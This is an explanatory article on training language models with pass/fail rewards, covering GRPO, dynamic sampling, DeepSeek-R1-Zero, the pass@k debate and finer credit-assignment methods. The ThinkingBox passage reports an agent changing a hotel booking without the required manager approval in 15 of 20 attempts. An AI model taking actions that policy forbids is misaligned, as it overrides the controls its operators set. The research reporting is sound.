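Uninformative groups are therefore a problem both at the start of training and near the end. They are also more common when a dataset mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Applying the formula to its average pass rate of 50% gives less than 1% uninformative groups, but the actual share is 92%.

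DAPO addresses this with *dynamic sampling*, in which the program discards every group whose attempts all get the same score and samples new problems until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful groups constant but does not make success more common. If it chose at random in the all-or-nothing task, the program would go through about 128 groups, or roughly 1,000 attempts, to find one group it could use.

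The evidence on dynamic sampling is mixed. In DAPO's own experiment, training with it reached the same performance sooner. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that it required substantially more computation and that, after accuracy peaked at around step 75, training without it did better.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, because it discards most groups from hard ones. The paper's own method gives hard problems more attempts. If the pass rate is 2%, eight attempts include a success 15% of the time, and 64 attempts include one 73% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) adds that a fixed group of eight wastes computation on easier problems, where two to four attempts are often enough to get both right and wrong answers.

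*SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a system that gives a problem two attempts instead of eight if the model solved it in every attempt on the last visit. This frees attempts for other problems, which can get up to 16. The system also scores failures by severity, so a group of attempts that all fail can still produce useful comparisons.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that a terminal reward can be enough to train a language model. Guo, Yang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pre-trained model, without first training it on worked solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format, but not on the reasoning itself.

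The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students. Taking the most common of several answers raised its score to 86.7%. For comparison, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model. During training, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It also began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although it was not rewarded directly for these habits.

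R1-Zero's base model had already learned from a huge amount of text, so the result doesn't show that a terminal reward would be enough for an untrained network. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, flaws that its reward did not penalize.

DeepSeek therefore trained its main model, R1, in several stages. It began with thousands of conversational examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised training, and finally added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, hardly more than R1-Zero, but 87.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness on which R1-Zero scored 24.7%. Most of the mathematical skill came from the terminal reward, and the other stages made the model more useful for ordinary requests.

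The simple pass/fail reward is still common. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) calls it common practice for reasoning and combines it with dynamic sampling and a looser limit on how much a token's probability can increase (28% instead of 20%).

Developers now also use terminal rewards to train agents that act through software. In *ThinkingBox* (2026), Kundu and Milletari of Microsoft describe a system that checks the records an agent leaves behind instead of relying on its final message. In one test, a traveller asked for a cheaper hotel room, a change that company policy required a manager to approve. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of training on other tasks with this kind of check as the reward, it left the booking unchanged in all 20. The number of benchmark tasks it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38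 to 107 out of 507, though it still failed most tasks at least once.

### Why such a crude signal can work

A pre-trained model often starts with a pass rate high enough to learn from. R1-Zero started at 15.6%, and at that rate a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 74% of the time. Wolfe argues that this starting point also makes simpler training methods practical. PPO's designers wanted to stabilize training for networks that learned Atari games or robot movement from scratch, while a language model needs only modest adjustment.

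Text also removes a source of noise, because the next state is always the old text plus the token the model just wrote. The outcome of an attempt therefore depends only on what the model writes, and not on outside factors such as an opponent, the weather or slipping wheels. Agents that use websites or talk to people lose some of this advantage, because the same action can get different responses.

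Repeated attempts are also easy to run. A program can give the model the same problem eight times in parallel and average the rewards to estimate the starting state's value. With a robot, someone would have to put everything back in place before each attempt.

### The dispute over new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training a language model from one reward at the end makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve but does not give it new reasoning abilities. They measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model with pass rate $p$ on a problem solves it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

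Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score with one attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, where one success is enough, the base model averages 96% but the trained model only 50%, because it never solves B.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained from reward did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. In one training run, the score with one attempt kept rising while the score with 256 attempts fell.

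The base models' successes do not seem to be mainly lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 school-level problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of them. They also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems it could solve.

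This is good evidence that reward training can narrow the range of problems a model can solve. It is weaker evidence that such training cannot add abilities, because whether an ability counts as new or just more reliable depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a solution takes fifty two-way choices, and training on shorter problems raises the chance of getting each choice right from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance of solving the problem in one attempt rises from about 1 in $10^{15}$ to 0.5%, and the chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts rises from practically zero to 99%. Making each choice more reliable has therefore let the model solve a problem that was out of its reach.

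Some later work supports this possibility. The model in *AuXSpec* learned to solve problems that it had failed in every attempt before training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's abilities if the problems follow a curriculum. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training, better exploration and multi-turn interaction with an environment might change the result.

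### Dividing the credit more finely

#### Continuing from intermediate points

*VinePPO* (2024) has the model complete a solution several times from each reasoning step, as in automatic step labelling. It uses these completions to estimate the value of each step, replacing PPO's critic, which it found to perform poorly. On several sets of mathematics problems, the method consistently beat PPO and methods that give all tokens equal credit. The estimates come from actual outcomes, so the model cannot raise them with a more pleasing style, as it can with a process reward model. But the method needs many extra completions for every solution.

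*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProVer, a method that reduces this computation by testing one short segment per group of attempts. A second language model compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. ProVer then runs eight continuations from just before the segment and eight from just after it. If two of the first eight succeed and six of the second eight do, ProVer adds the difference in success rates, 0.5, to the advantage of every token in the segment.

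The judge only decides where to look, so a bad choice mostly wastes continuations. But eight continuations give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 50% at both points, the second set will still do better about 40% of the time by chance. ProVer ignores negative differences, so these errors don't cancel out.

Jung and colleagues gave GRPO as many extra attempts as ProVer used, and its average score did not improve, so the extra data alone does not explain ProVer's gain. On all three sets of tasks, choosing segments at random worked less well than choosing them with the judge. The researchers also tested SPO-chain, which estimates values at many points in each successful attempt. It scored below GRPO with a 2-billion-parameter model and about the same with a 4-billion-parameter one, and it generated 78% more tokens than GRPO on household tasks. ProVer generated 2%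 to 17% more tokens than GRPO.

#### Comparing actions taken in the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduces GiGPO, which needs no extra attempts. It looks for states that occur in several attempts at the same task and compares what the agent did there. *State2State* (2026) writes the resulting advantage as

$$A(a_t) = A^E(\tau) + \omega\, A^S(a_t),$$

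where $A^E$ compares whole episodes, $A^S$ compares actions taken in the same state, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the second comparison.

Suppose five attempts at a household task reach the same closed fridge. The agent opens it in three attempts, two of which succeed, and walks away in the other two, which both fail. The average result from that state is 0.4. Before any scaling, opening the fridge gets extra credit of about 0.27 because it averages 0.67, and walking away gets −0.4 because it averages 0.

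Agents often return to the same room or web page, but separate lines of reasoning almost never reach the same state, so GiGPO has little to compare in an ordinary mathematics solution.

#### Checking what a search found

An agent that answers questions by searching may find the right document and still give a wrong answer, in which case GRPO penalizes the good search. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each search by how much the documents it returns help predict the known right answer. After each search, a frozen copy of the model computes the answer's average log-probability per token, given only the question and the documents found so far.

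Suppose this value starts at −8, the first search raises it to −4, and the second search returns a misleading document that lowers it to −7. The better of the two versions credits each search with the change in value from just before that search to the end of the episode. If the episode ends after the second search, the first search gets +1 and the second gets −3, before scaling. The frozen copy's input excludes the agent's reasoning, so the agent cannot raise the value by hinting at an answer there. A search that finds no new documents gets no positive credit.

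Wang and colleagues' method resembles potential-based shaping, but its potential does not return to zero at the end of the episode, so the extra credit can change which policy is best. They limit this effect by keeping the extra credit between −0.2 and +0.2. The method avoids generating extra text, but training requires additional passes through the network and a known answer to every question.

The method can learn from many groups of attempts that GRPO cannot use. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it gave a nonzero signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every attempt failed. But getting a signal from more groups does not by itself make the trained model more accurate. A version that credited only the search query, without the reasoning that led to it, gave a signal in 98.0% of such groups but produced a less accurate model than GRPO did.

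*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) shows another reason to credit searches separately. Training on final answers made an agent called Search-R1 more accurate on all seven sets of questions in the study, but on one of them, the share of its correct answers supported by the retrieved documents fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. The study's remedy gives less credit to a correct answer that doesn't use the available evidence. When a search finds the evidence but the answer is wrong, it penalizes the answer more than the search. The method needs no extra models or attempts.

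#### Learning from feedback on failed attempts

A failed program often produces an error message that helps the model fix it. *MURPHY* (2025) trains models to use such messages. The model first writes eight programs. For each one that fails, it writes eight more, with the failed program and its test results added to the prompt. In the main version, the failed program then gets the highest reward that any of its successors earned.

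This rule rewards mistakes that help later attempts succeed, but it can also reward mistakes that don't help. If each of eight new attempts has a 10% chance of success regardless of the error message, there is a 57% chance that at least one succeeds and the first program gets full credit. The rule also gives a failed program that leads to a fix as much reward as one that works immediately. Averaging the new attempts' rewards would reduce both problems, but it did worse in most of *MURPHY*'s comparisons.

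The tree of attempts can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. *MURPHY* therefore discards groups with little variation in reward before updating the model. This shortened each training step by 21% with only a small loss in performance.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to grade individual tokens. Their method, SDPO, shows the model the feedback on its attempt, or a successful attempt from the same group, and has it recompute the probability of each token it wrote. With feedback $f$ on problem $x$, the credit for token $y_t$ is

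$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before the token. In one example, the model wrote a program to list the numbers up to $n$, and the feedback said not to include $n$. The tokens that set the end of the range became less likely, while most others barely changed. This is on-policy distillation with the model as its own teacher.

SDPO can learn before its first success because error messages provide information even when every reward is zero. On very hard programming problems, it needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions. It adds only a short computation to each update because it grades existing text instead of generating more. But it depends on the model's ability to interpret its own mistakes, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

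In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), a model revises its answer after a critique, and training then makes the revised answer more likely as a first attempt.

### How large the gains are

The table compares these methods with GRPO or a close variant. The scores are percentages, and the rows come from different tests.

| Method | Source of the figures | Model size, in billions of parameters | Score with GRPO | Score with the method |
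|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, agent tasks | Jung and colleagues | 2; 4 | 54.1; 60.1 | 55.5; 59.9 |
| GiGPO, search | Wang and colleagues | 3; 7 | 37.2; 37.8 | 37.0; 41.1 |
| ProVer, agent tasks | Jung and colleagues | 2; 4 | 54.1; 60.1 | 59.4; 64.4 |
| Evidence-based credit, search | Wang and colleagues | 3; 7 | 37.2; 37.8 | 38.2; 42.6 |
| MURPHY, programming with three tries | *MURPHY* | 1.7; 4; 7 | 58.5; 71.4; 33.6 | 62.0; 73.3; 39.7 |
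| SDPO, programming | Hübotter and colleagues | 8 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| SDPO, science and tool use | Hübotter and colleagues | 7 and 8, averaged | 66.6 | 70.2 |

Most of the gains are between one and eight percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GRPO alone raised the 3-billion-parameter model from 21.8% to 37.2%, so finer credit assignment added about one point to GRPO's 15-point gain. With the larger model, it added nearly five points to a gain of eight.

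The smaller gains could be due to chance or minor details of the training method. Wang and colleagues also tested RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. The advantages it computes differ from GRPO's only in scale, but it scored 1.8 points lower than GRPO with the smaller model and 2.7 points higher with the larger one. Jung and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times, but this does not measure how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

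SDPO's programming result measures how well the model learned the 131 problems it trained on, because training used half of the tests for each problem and the final evaluation used all of the tests for the same problems. The science and tool-use tasks had separate test questions, so the 3.6-point gain there is better evidence of a general improvement.

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* used the largest model and reports a gain over Search-R1 of 6.3 points with 30 billion parameters and 5.7 points with 3 billion. It is unclear whether larger models benefit more. The gains from SDPO and evidence-based credit grew with model size, but ProVer's were slightly smaller with the larger of its two models.

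### Signs in the training log

The designer should record the share of groups in which every attempt fails separately from the share in which every attempt succeeds, because the two call for different changes. If every attempt fails in most groups, the model needs easier problems, more attempts at each one, or feedback that distinguishes between failures. If every attempt succeeds in most groups, it needs harder problems. If mixed groups are common but the pass rate does not rise, assigning credit more finely within each attempt is worth trying.

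The designer can detect narrowing by measuring how many of a fixed set of held-out problems the model solves in one attempt, and how many it solves at least once in many attempts. If the first number rises during training while the second falls, the model is becoming more reliable on some problems and losing the ability to solve others.

Designers of agents should also check what happens before the final answer. After GRPO training, Wang and colleagues' smaller model used all three of its allowed searches on every question, but the share of episodes with a repeated query rose from 24% to 42%. The model also became more accurate, so a designer who looked only at the reward would have missed the wasted searches.
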